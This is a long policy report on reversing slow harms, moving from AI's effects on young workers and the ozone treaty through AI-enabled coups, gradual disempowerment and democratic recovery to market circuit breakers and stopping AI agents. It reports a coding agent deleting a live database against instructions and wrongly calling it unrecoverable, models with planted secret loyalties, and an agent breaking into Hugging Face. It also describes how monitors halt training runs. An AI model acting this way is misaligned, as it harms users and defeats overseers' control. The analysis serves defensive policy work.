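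Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used US government survey data to study unemployment instead. They found no significant rise among recent graduates in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This could fit the payroll results if graduates who could not enter exposed occupations found other work. Their careers might still suffer, but unemployment figures would not show it.

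So far, lawmakers have mostly proposed collecting more data. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a Senate hearing in July on a bill that would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. One witness, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, said some of the hiring slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. Better surveys would help settle that, but the layoff rule would miss harm from reduced hiring.

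CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes another bill, this one with a trigger. Senator Ron Wyden proposed in October to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumps. This could help in a general slump, but the overall rate is a poor indicator of job losses among young workers. In the payroll data, 22- to 25-year-olds lost about 6% of their jobs to the decline in exposed occupations, and they make up less than a tenth of the workforce. Even if none of those jobs had been replaced elsewhere, total employment would have fallen by less than 0.6%.

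Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, announced a public dashboard that will update their main results monthly. The dashboard provides an indicator and a baseline, and there are people to watch them, but nobody has agreed what level of the indicator would require the government to act.

Waiting for better evidence is reasonable when the right remedy depends on the cause. A tax on AI would do little for young workers if interest rates were the problem. But apprenticeships could help them in either case, and delay can do harm. Justin Heck of the advocacy group Opportunity@Work warned at the hearing that companies may be dismantling the pipeline that produces their future managers. A firm that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 might not notice a shortage of people with ten years' experience until 2033, and giving new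 hires that experience would take another ten years.

### The ozone layer

Governments have dealt successfully with at least one slow, global harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley research station had fallen by roughly a third in about a decade. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low ozone levels, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors.

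Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone loss. The treaty at first required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Research flights that year found that ozone was low where reactive chlorine was high, which was strong evidence that CFCs were to blame. The protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, and governments soon tightened it into an almost complete phase-out. According to the United Nations' 2022 assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The recovery can't undo the skin cancers that the extra ultraviolet light causes in the meantime.

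Ozone loss was easier to deal with than reduced hiring for several reasons. The British had measured ozone at Halley since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs, so the baseline was much harder to dispute. The fall was also far larger than the usual year-to-year variation. Chemists could test for traces that CFCs would leave and other suspected causes would not. Governments knew whom to regulate because fairly few companies made CFCs, and consumers gave up little because those companies could develop substitutes.

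Scientists also kept monitoring the atmosphere after the treaty took effect. In 2018 they reported that one banned gas, CFC-11, was declining more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess gas to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years.

Entry-level hiring involves many thousands of employers and several plausible causes, so the evidence may never be as clear as it was from those flights. Governments could still follow the protocol's approach. They could adopt a modest measure early, set dates to review the evidence, and then strengthen or drop the measure.

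## Can a harm be reversed once it weakens the institutions that would reverse it?

*Entrenchment* is the process by which a harm, as it grows, weakens the people or institutions that could reverse it. It can make a harm politically irreversible even when the repair would be cheap and simple. The ozone hole, by contrast, did no damage to the governments that had to deal with it. Diplomats could still meet, scientists could still publish awkward measurements, and voters could still remove a minister who ignored the evidence.

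Suppose a mayor steals from a city's road budget. The city auditor could expose the theft, so the mayor appoints a friend as auditor and uses some of the stolen money to buy the local newspaper. Paying the money back is no harder than before, but fewer people can now discover the theft or make the mayor repay it.

### How entrenchment changes the odds

The following illustration and its rates are this report's own invention. Suppose many countries suffer the same harm, and people reverse it at a continuous rate of 10% a year. If that rate never changes, almost every country eventually recovers. The share still suffering after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*), or about 5% after 30 years.

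Now suppose that entrenchment halves the rate every five years, so it is 5% after five years and 2.5% after ten. Adding up the rate over all future time gives a finite total:

0.1 × 5 / ln 2 ≈ 0.72.

The share of countries that never recover is e^(−0.72), or about 49%.

| Years since the harm began | Not reversed, constant rate | Not reversed, rate halves every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 70% |
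| 10 | 37% | 58% |
| 20 | 14% | 51% |
| 30 | 5% | 49% |
| No time limit | 0% | 49% |

After five years the two columns differ by only nine percentage points, so observers could easily mistake an entrenching harm for an ordinary one.

Delay also does far more damage when harm becomes entrenched. If nobody tries to reverse the harm for the first five years and the recovery rate is constant, each recovery comes five years later. With entrenchment, the rate has already fallen to 5% by the time people start trying, and 70% of countries never recover.

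Slowing entrenchment so that the repair rate halves only every ten years would cut the permanent share from 49% to 24%. Doubling the starting repair rate to 20% would have the same effect. Protecting the auditor's job can therefore be as useful as giving the auditor more staff.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

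Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. A recent case from South Korea shows how much refusal can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within about three hours. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

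Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check:

- **Replacing people who might refuse.** A ruler could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the ruler alone. Commanders would be cautious about autonomous weapons, but fear of a rival could push them to deploy the weapons before anyone has settled whose orders they should accept. In civilian agencies, loyal systems could help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents.
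- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users. Armies and agencies that bought the model would then be installing the plotter's agents themselves. If AI does most of the work of building the next model, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and run millions of copies to plan, hack and design weapons. They might not need to match a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

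A plot is also easier to hide when it needs fewer people. If it needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is less than 1%. If AI cuts the number to five, the chance rises to 77%. Real plotters pick people they trust, so both chances of secrecy are probably higher, but a smaller group would still be less likely to be exposed.

Nobody is known to have tried any of this, so the evidence is indirect. It is strongest for secret loyalties, because researchers have planted hidden objectives and triggers in models and found that some survive safety training. It is much weaker for replacing soldiers, since machines would have to guard buildings and detain people as well as fly and shoot. But a plotter might need only enough machines to do what the most reluctant units would refuse.

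### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a harm that could happen without anyone plotting it and without a sudden advance in AI. They argue that governments and markets serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that governments and markets depend on human work, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

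A government funded by its citizens' taxes benefits when they earn well. It also depends on police officers, who may refuse to attack a crowd, and on officials and judges, who use discretion in applying the law. If AI produces most of the wealth and does most of this work, the government has much less to lose by neglecting citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If that share falls toward zero, most people lose their main source of influence as customers, unless someone gives them money.

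Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back on AI may fall behind its rivals. A remedy for one problem can also cause another. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that needs them less than it used to.

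Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay well off but have less and less say, and a severe one, in which they struggle to get food, land and energy. Economic output could grow quickly in both, so the usual statistics would look good. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", although they believe people can still intervene.

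Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives good reasons to doubt parts of this account. They expect people to move into work that AI has not taken over, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, people will keep the power to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition puts firms that supervise closely at a disadvantage. Who is right probably depends on how much profit a firm gives up by keeping people in charge, which nobody knows yet.

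*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) questions the assumption, made by both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Unrest or a collapse in consumer spending could cut off the investment that AI development needs. That would slow development in the severe outcome, but hardly at all in the milder one, where people remain prosperous and have little reason to rebel.

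Governments also have reasons other than economic dependence to listen to their citizens. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies try hard not to offend them because they vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. But it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived, so its example is mainly a reason to decide early who will control AI revenue.

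### The last good chance to stop each harm

The table gives this report's own judgement of when people could still see and stop each of these harms.

| Harm | What people could see | Last good chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI replaces soldiers and officials | Contracts, budgets and military exercises | While enough people remain whose refusal would matter |
| Secret loyalties | Very little from outside; perhaps traces in the training data or inside the model | Before an army or agency installs the model, or the model helps to build its successor |
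| Exclusive access | Restrictions that staff inside the project would notice | When leaders first reserve a model for themselves |
| Gradual disempowerment | A falling share of taxes, wages and decisions that depend on people | While governments and firms still need people's work |

The good chances to stop a coup all come before the attempt. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend preventive measures, such as training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties and having several independent bodies oversee the most capable projects. The hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the audits would need deep access to the models.

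Gradual disempowerment may never produce an event that alarms everyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand those laws. These indicators would need a fixed baseline, or each generation would treat its own smaller influence as normal. They would also need a threshold that triggers action, but Kulveit and colleagues list where the critical thresholds lie as an open research question. They expect direct limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs people, the harder they will try to get around it.

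### How often do democracies recover?

Elected leaders who dismantle democracy offer the closest historical test, because they weaken the courts, newspapers and elections that could remove them. Political scientists call a large decline in a country's level of democracy *autocratization*.

*When autocratization is reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025) examines declines in democracy from 1900 to 2023 and finds that 52% became "U-turns", in which a linked recovery closely followed the decline. Over the last 30 years the figure was 73%. In 90% of U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy.

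Those figures include many countries that were not democracies to begin with, so some recoveries only brought back a milder dictatorship. Nord and Lindberg (2025) look at democracies separately in *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, a brief for V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy around the world. Of the 99 declines that began in democracies, roughly 80% led to a breakdown, meaning the country ceased to be a democracy. But 46% of all 99 declines ended in a U-turn after a breakdown. Only nine democracies stopped a decline before they broke down, eight of them in the last 30 years.

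Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) object in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that most recent democratic recoveries do not last. Among countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, nearly 90% failed to sustain their restored level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi did, and both had ceased to be democracies by the sixth year.

Somer and McCoy's *Alarm or Caution* (2026) uses a different list of countries and also finds few lasting recoveries. Of 25 countries where elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990, four have regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. The other three recoveries were too recent to judge, and another six countries had only just begun to improve, so the record may get better. The count also depends heavily on how recovery is defined. Bianchi and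 colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of a recovery that went wrong, because in 2018 the president elected to restore democracy tried to install the former strongman as prime minister.

The two sides mostly measure different things. Nord and colleagues ask whether a country regained its earlier level of democracy, and their critics ask whether it stayed there. Advocates of resilience can fairly say that authoritarian rule is often reversible. Even a recovery that fails after four years gives people four years of freer elections and newspapers. But a strategy that relies on recovery needs recoveries to last, and they often haven't.

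### Does reversal get harder with time?

According to Nord and Lindberg, successful recoveries halted the decline after four years on average and reversed it after six. No democracy, except possibly Bolivia, has regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. Some declines end in stable autocracy, which is why V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer counts Russia and Türkiye as autocratizing.

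Entrenchment would produce this pattern, but so could differences between autocrats that existed from the start. Suppose half of all autocrats are weak, with a 30% annual rate of removal, and half are strong, with a rate of 2%, and neither rate changes. At first the average rate is 16%. After ten years nearly all the weak ones have gone, and the average for those who remain is under 4%, although no individual autocrat has become harder to remove. In that case, acting early would matter less than the ten-year record suggests.

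Case histories are better evidence that entrenchment is real, because they show how it works. Poland's Law and Justice party filled the country's Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists after it won power in 2015. When it lost in 2023, Bianchi and colleagues report, the Tribunal obstructed the new government's attempts to make public media independent, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, used his powers against a reform of the Tribunal. The new government had to either follow the rules and wait years for the loyalists to leave, or remove them quickly and weaken respect for the law it wanted to restore.

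New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after his predecessor had imprisoned him. He decriminalised criticism of the president, but according to Bianchi and colleagues, his government later stopped opposition parties from organising and brought in an intrusive cybercrime law.

AI could make this part of recovery easier or harder. A new government can delete a surveillance system in an afternoon, but it may have to wait decades for a judge to retire. However, the government would have to be willing to give up the surveillance system, and it would have to know about any secret loyalty in the AI systems it kept.

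### Why the warning comes late

Somer and McCoy use the term "regime uncertainty" for disagreement about whether a government is threatening democracy or just carrying out policies its opponents dislike. Such a government often acts legally and one step at a time, so each step looks too small to justify an emergency response.

In 2010 the Turkish government put 26 constitutional amendments to voters as a single package. Most extended civil liberties or social rights, but several made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Supporters of democracy could all read the amendments, but they disagreed about what the government would do with them.

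Acting too early is also dangerous, because a badly chosen response can speed up entrenchment. In 2002 and 2003, Hugo Chávez's opponents in Venezuela tried and failed to remove him through a military coup, a general strike and mass protests. They then boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which allowed his party to take control of the legislature and the Supreme Court. By the time they united and won a large legislative majority in 2015, democracy had been declining for about 15 years. Nord and Lindberg cite research suggesting that irregular attempts to remove such a leader are the most likely to end in the breakdown of democracy.

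A trigger that everyone accepted in advance could help with both problems. Presidential term limits work this way, because a president who tries to abolish one gives every group the same warning at the same time. An equivalent for AI might be a law that no autonomous weapon may operate unless two separate authorities can each switch it off. A leader who wanted an exception would have to ask for it openly.

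### Would AI weaken the usual means of reversal?

Nord and Lindberg attribute most recent U-turns to some combination of courts, elections, united oppositions, protest, and pressure from civil society and the media. AI would affect these in different ways.

*Strikes and defections* seem most exposed. A dock strike has little force if automated cranes keep unloading the ships, and protesters can't persuade a drone to switch sides. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with advanced surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on anyone.

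*Elections* depend less on whether the economy needs people. An honestly counted vote removes a government whether or not the voters have jobs. According to Nord and Lindberg, election integrity helped bring about almost half of the U-turns from autocratization to democratization between 2000 and 2023. AI can flood a campaign with false stories, but officials and volunteers can also use it to find and answer them. The more serious danger is that a ruler who no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers may ignore the result.

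Courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings. An AI system built to follow the law could be more dependable than an official who fears for their family's safety. Much depends on whether its developers gave the law priority over the head of the agency, and on whether anyone can verify this.

Autocratizing governments often make the free press one of their first targets. V-Dem's 2026 report finds that 32 of 44 such governments were censoring the media. AI makes censorship cheaper because it can read every article and message, a job that once needed thousands of censors. AI also helps reporters search leaked documents, but this is useful only where someone can still publish what they find.

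Rulers' own mistakes have helped too. Nord and Lindberg mention autocrats who called a referendum because they overestimated their support, and others who lost legitimacy through corruption or economic mismanagement. Good AI advice could prevent such mistakes. But a model trained to please may give rulers the advice they want to hear, as courtiers do.

AI that could replace most workers and soldiers would probably make reversal harder, because people rely on strikes and defections when a ruler ignores elections and courts. Present systems are far from that, and the methods that worked in the past are still available. The historical recovery rates are therefore a better guide to the next few years than to a time when governments can manage without most of their citizens.

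### Does restricting AI cause the harm it is meant to prevent?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation leaves powerful AI with a few companies or governments, which increases the risk of concentrated power. They would usually place control at the lowest level possible, with the people and organisations that use AI, and they often favour making powerful AI more widely available. They also point out that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

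The account of AI-enabled coups lists exclusive access as one of three dangers, which supports the case for open models. A licensing system that left one company or one government project with the strongest models would make a coup easier. Publishing a model's weights would also help against secret loyalties, because outsiders could examine the model.

But releasing models widely does little to stop a ruler from replacing soldiers and officials with loyal machines. It might not equalise power either, because a government with a huge data centre can run a million copies of a model that a citizen can barely run once. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that competition among many users of AI pushes people out of decisions, wide availability could also speed up gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that defending against a superintelligent system would require concentrating power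 and controlling AI centrally, which is the opposite of what they think defending against misuse requires.

The conflict is less severe when a restriction is narrow. Keeping detailed help with dangerous viruses from the public gives a company very little political power, whereas reserving the best general-purpose model for a dozen officials gives them a great deal. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography fall in between. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers, but secrecy leaves the companies and the government with knowledge they could use to spy on opponents. In such cases it matters who else is told, and telling an intelligence agency is a poor substitute for telling a court or a multiparty legislative committee.

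Governments can therefore restrict who may use a capability while increasing the number of people who oversee it. Davidson and his co-authors similarly recommend that several parties share access to the strongest systems and that none be able to use them unchecked. This is harder to arrange than either secrecy or open release, and the overseers may be captured, as Poland's Tribunal was. Each restriction could expire after a year unless the legislature votes to renew it, which would be a partial safeguard. Opponents of a restriction would then not have to win a repeal vote against those who benefit from it, although a legislature full of loyalists would renew it every time.

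## Can automated systems be built so that errors can be stopped and undone?

Reversing a harm is easier if people have prepared to do it. Stock exchanges have made such preparations for decades, because automated trading can lose large sums before anyone understands what has gone wrong. Exchanges can halt trading and can sometimes cancel completed trades, though halting has proved much easier than cancelling.

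### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. Five days later, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, described the events to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010). The percentages that follow show how far the Dow Jones average of 30 large companies was below the previous day's close.

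| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The Dow was down 1.5% |
| 2:42 p.m. | Down 3.9% |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | A Chicago exchange paused trading in its main share-index future for five seconds |
| 2:47 p.m. | Down 9.2%, the lowest point |
| About 90 seconds later | The Dow had regained 543 of the 573 points it lost after 2:42 |
| 4:00 p.m. | Down 3.2% at the close |

That September, staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published a joint report on the crash. They emphasised a mutual fund company's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program making the sale aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Other researchers dispute how much this sale mattered,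 and US prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the same market that day.

At 2:45:28 the futures price fell by more than 1% in half a second, partly because investors had standing orders to sell automatically if the price dropped far enough. The exchange's software then stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still submit orders during the pause, so buyers could arrive while the chain of automatic sales was on hold. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

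One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and share prices kept falling for more than a minute after the pause. Procter & Gamble lost about 37% at its worst. One stock that had opened above $40 sold for a penny, because dealers had posted offers to buy at one cent that they never expected anyone to accept. When serious buyers withdrew, automatic orders to sell at the best available price went through at one cent. Schapiro observed that automated systems "will follow their coded logic regardless of outcome", and thought a person would probably have prevented such trades. The SEC approved a ban on these token offers in November 2010.

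### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system *tightly coupled* if each step leads to the next so quickly and automatically that people have little chance to intervene. A chemical plant, for example, often can't leave a reaction half finished, whereas a university is loosely coupled because it can postpone an exam without much harm. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex enough for their parts to interact in unexpected ways.

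Electronic markets fit this description well. Schapiro told Congress that an order for one stock could trigger automatic trades in others within milliseconds. A pause in trading loosens the coupling and lengthens the escalation time, and it works even when nobody knows what caused the trouble.

A pause works best if everyone pauses together. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares while rival exchanges kept trading automatically. Some people thought the slowdown drove orders to exchanges with too few buyers, and others thought it attracted buyers.

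### Circuit breakers and price bands

A *market-wide circuit breaker* halts trading in all US shares after a large fall. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless the trading day is nearly over. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 2010 crash did not trigger the older version of this rule because the market as a whole did not fall far enough.

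The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes a further safeguard, approved in 2012, for sudden moves in a single share. Under *limit up-limit down*, exchanges block trades in a share outside a band around its average price over the last five minutes. For a large company the band is usually 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

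Perrow warned that safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents of their own. Something like this happened on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many companies' shares and are themselves traded like a share. Traders normally price such a fund by looking at the shares it owns. Other safeguards kept nearly half of those shares from trading when the New York exchange opened that morning, so traders had to guess what the funds were worth.

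Financial Advisor reported that, according to SEC staff, narrow bands on one exchange, NYSE Arca, then limited how fast funds could rebound after a halt. The way the system set the first band of the day also caused trouble. If a fund worth $38 had no trades in the opening auction, and the best offers were $10 from a buyer and $40 from a seller, the system centred the band on the midpoint, $25, so nobody could trade at $38. Since July 2016 the system has used the previous day's closing price instead.

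Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that only 302 of 1,569 funds had a trading pause. The episode is a reason to test how safeguards affect one another, but only a weak reason to remove them.

Halts could also speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before trading stops. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how this "magnet effect" could arise. China in January 2016 looks like an example. Its new circuit breaker paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reopened after the 5% pause and its fall reached 7% within about two minutes. Regulators suspended the system that night. But an American industry group found no significant rush to sell before the four market-wide halts of March 2020. The group included the exchanges that run the system, so it was not neutral.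 Its finding is still plausible, because the first two American limits were six percentage points apart, while the Chinese limits were only two points apart.

### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can cancel trades that a market halt comes too late to prevent, such as the sale of a $40 share for a penny. On the evening of 6 May 2010, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. They eventually voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. They did not need to know what had caused the crash, and five days later SEC chair Mary Schapiro still could not name a single cause.

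The cut-off was harsh on people whose trades fell just short of it. If a share had last traded at $40, the cut-off was $16. Someone who sold at $15 got the share back, but someone who sold at $17 was left with a $23 loss.

Cancelling trades could also hurt the buyers who had helped stop the fall. Suppose a trader bought 100 of these shares at $10 and sold them minutes later at $30, for a profit of $2,000. The exchanges cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand, so the trader still owed someone 100 shares. Buying them at $39 would have turned the profit into a loss of $900. A trader who fears this may stay out of the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

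The SEC acknowledged that the process had not been transparent and that exchanges could choose the percentage after the event. The new rules set thresholds in advance. If prices go wrong in 20 or more securities within five minutes, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, works with the exchanges to void every trade at least 30% away from the reference price.

### Knight Capital

These clearer rules did little to help Knight Capital, a trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it began using new software that its technicians had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders activated an old program that no longer tracked whether an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades.

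Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own, Courthouse News reported. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, which survived only because investors put in $400 million.

Before trading began that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, according to Finance Magnates, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses started, Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's tool for monitoring its financial risk could not block orders when the firm passed its limits. The SEC (2013) found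 that the firm's safeguards were inadequate, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by 30% or more. Nearly all of Knight's other trades stood, because they were at believable prices and the other parties had traded in good faith. This was hard on Knight but probably right. If firms could cancel their mistakes at other people's expense, they would have less reason to prevent them, and nobody could rely on a completed trade. Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss, and the market kept operating.

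### Which AI uses resemble a stock market?

The exchanges could undo trades in 2010 largely because they had a complete record of them. Trades also took three business days to settle, so most of the money and shares had not yet changed hands when officials agreed on the cancellations that evening. A few exchanges agreed on a standard under rules that already bound their members, without an order from any single authority. The losses were also entries in accounts, which a clerk can correct.

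AI systems share these advantages to very different degrees.

| What the AI system does | What helps people undo a mistake | What they can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a company's software | Saved copies of earlier versions | What the faulty version did to users |
| Pays invoices | Bank records and delays before payment | Payments that a thief has already withdrawn |
| Decides benefit claims | Case files and legal power to repay | Eviction or untreated illness in the meantime |
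| Sends email | Copies of every message | What recipients have read |
| Controls machinery | A log of commands | Injuries |

Errors are easiest to stop and undo in software, though people still have to prepare. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database, despite his instructions to change nothing. The agent reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin tried the rollback feature anyway, and it worked. It would have been unwise to rely on the agent that caused the damage to judge whether recovery was possible. Replit then began separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

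### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system that can halt any research job connected to it. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) gives more detail in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job themselves. To continue, a job must repeatedly request more output from the model. Each request goes through a permission check, and the servers refuse it once someone has marked the job as stopped. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

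Unlike Knight's risk monitor, this system can act on what the monitors find. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a stop within 35 seconds of a decision would have limited the further loss to about $6 million. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it is working again. That rule is sensible for research, where a false alarm mostly wastes time, but it could be dangerous in a hospital that needed the model to keep equipment running.

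The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene. OpenAI took a week to notice the agent that broke into Hugging Face, and a faster switch would not have helped it notice sooner. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop a program the model has already started on someone else's computer.

OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning training for two weeks and, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, moved resources to safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

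OpenAI imposed a broader halt from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

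Training is loosely coupled in Perrow's sense, because developers save copies of a model along the way. They can stop for two weeks and resume, or return to an earlier copy if the latest one goes wrong. The obstacle is competition, since a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, whereas a circuit breaker stops every trader at once. Both of OpenAI's halts were its own decision. The second came less than three weeks after the first was due to end, which suggests that two weeks had not been enough to fix the containment, but also that the company was willing to stop again.

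### Identity, logs and rollback

Stopping an agent is harder for outsiders, who may not know whose it is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared tools for this, including identifiers that connect an agent to a responsible person or company, channels for reporting incidents, and ways to reverse an agent's actions. If an agent were flooding a clinic with false bookings, the clinic could use the agent's identifier to find out whom to call. Criminals would leave identifiers off their agents, so the clinic might also refuse bookings from agents without one.

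*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing agents. These include giving agents traceable identities, making them auditable and interruptible, and giving them no more access than their tasks need. Reversing an agent's actions is not one of the ten. Casper and Mindermann add that responsibility is spread across developers, the businesses that use agents, cloud companies and open-source projects, and that none of them can make agents safe alone. The exchanges had a much easier job in 2010, because a handful of officials could decide what to do in an evening.

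Databases already have a well-tested way to reverse changes. Before the software changes an entry, it writes the old value to a log, so it can restore that value if something goes wrong. If an agent wrongly alters 300 customers' addresses, staff can use such a log to restore them. But they first have to check for later changes, because restoring an old address would erase any correction a customer has made since. If the warehouse has already sent 12 parcels to the wrong places, someone must arrange replacements. Computer scientists call this a *compensating action*, because it makes up for a step that nobody can reverse.

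The log must also be stored where the agent can't edit it, and someone must have the job of acting on it. No one at Knight had that job, so the 97 warning emails achieved little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers to a plan for handling safety incidents, in which staff investigate the cause and scope, contain the problem and report it.

### Holding actions back

Where people can't undo an action, they can sometimes delay it. Suppose a faulty agent sends *r* messages an hour, the company holds each one for *h* hours before it leaves, and staff need *L* hours to notice the fault and stop the agent. If *L* is longer than *h*, the number of messages beyond recall is

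*r* × (*L* − *h*).

If an agent writes 1,000 messages an hour, each message is held for ten minutes before it is sent, and stopping the agent takes 30 minutes, about 333 messages will have gone out and 167 will still be waiting. A 30-minute hold would catch all 500. The exchanges had the equivalent of a three-day hold, because trades took that long to settle, and they needed only an evening.

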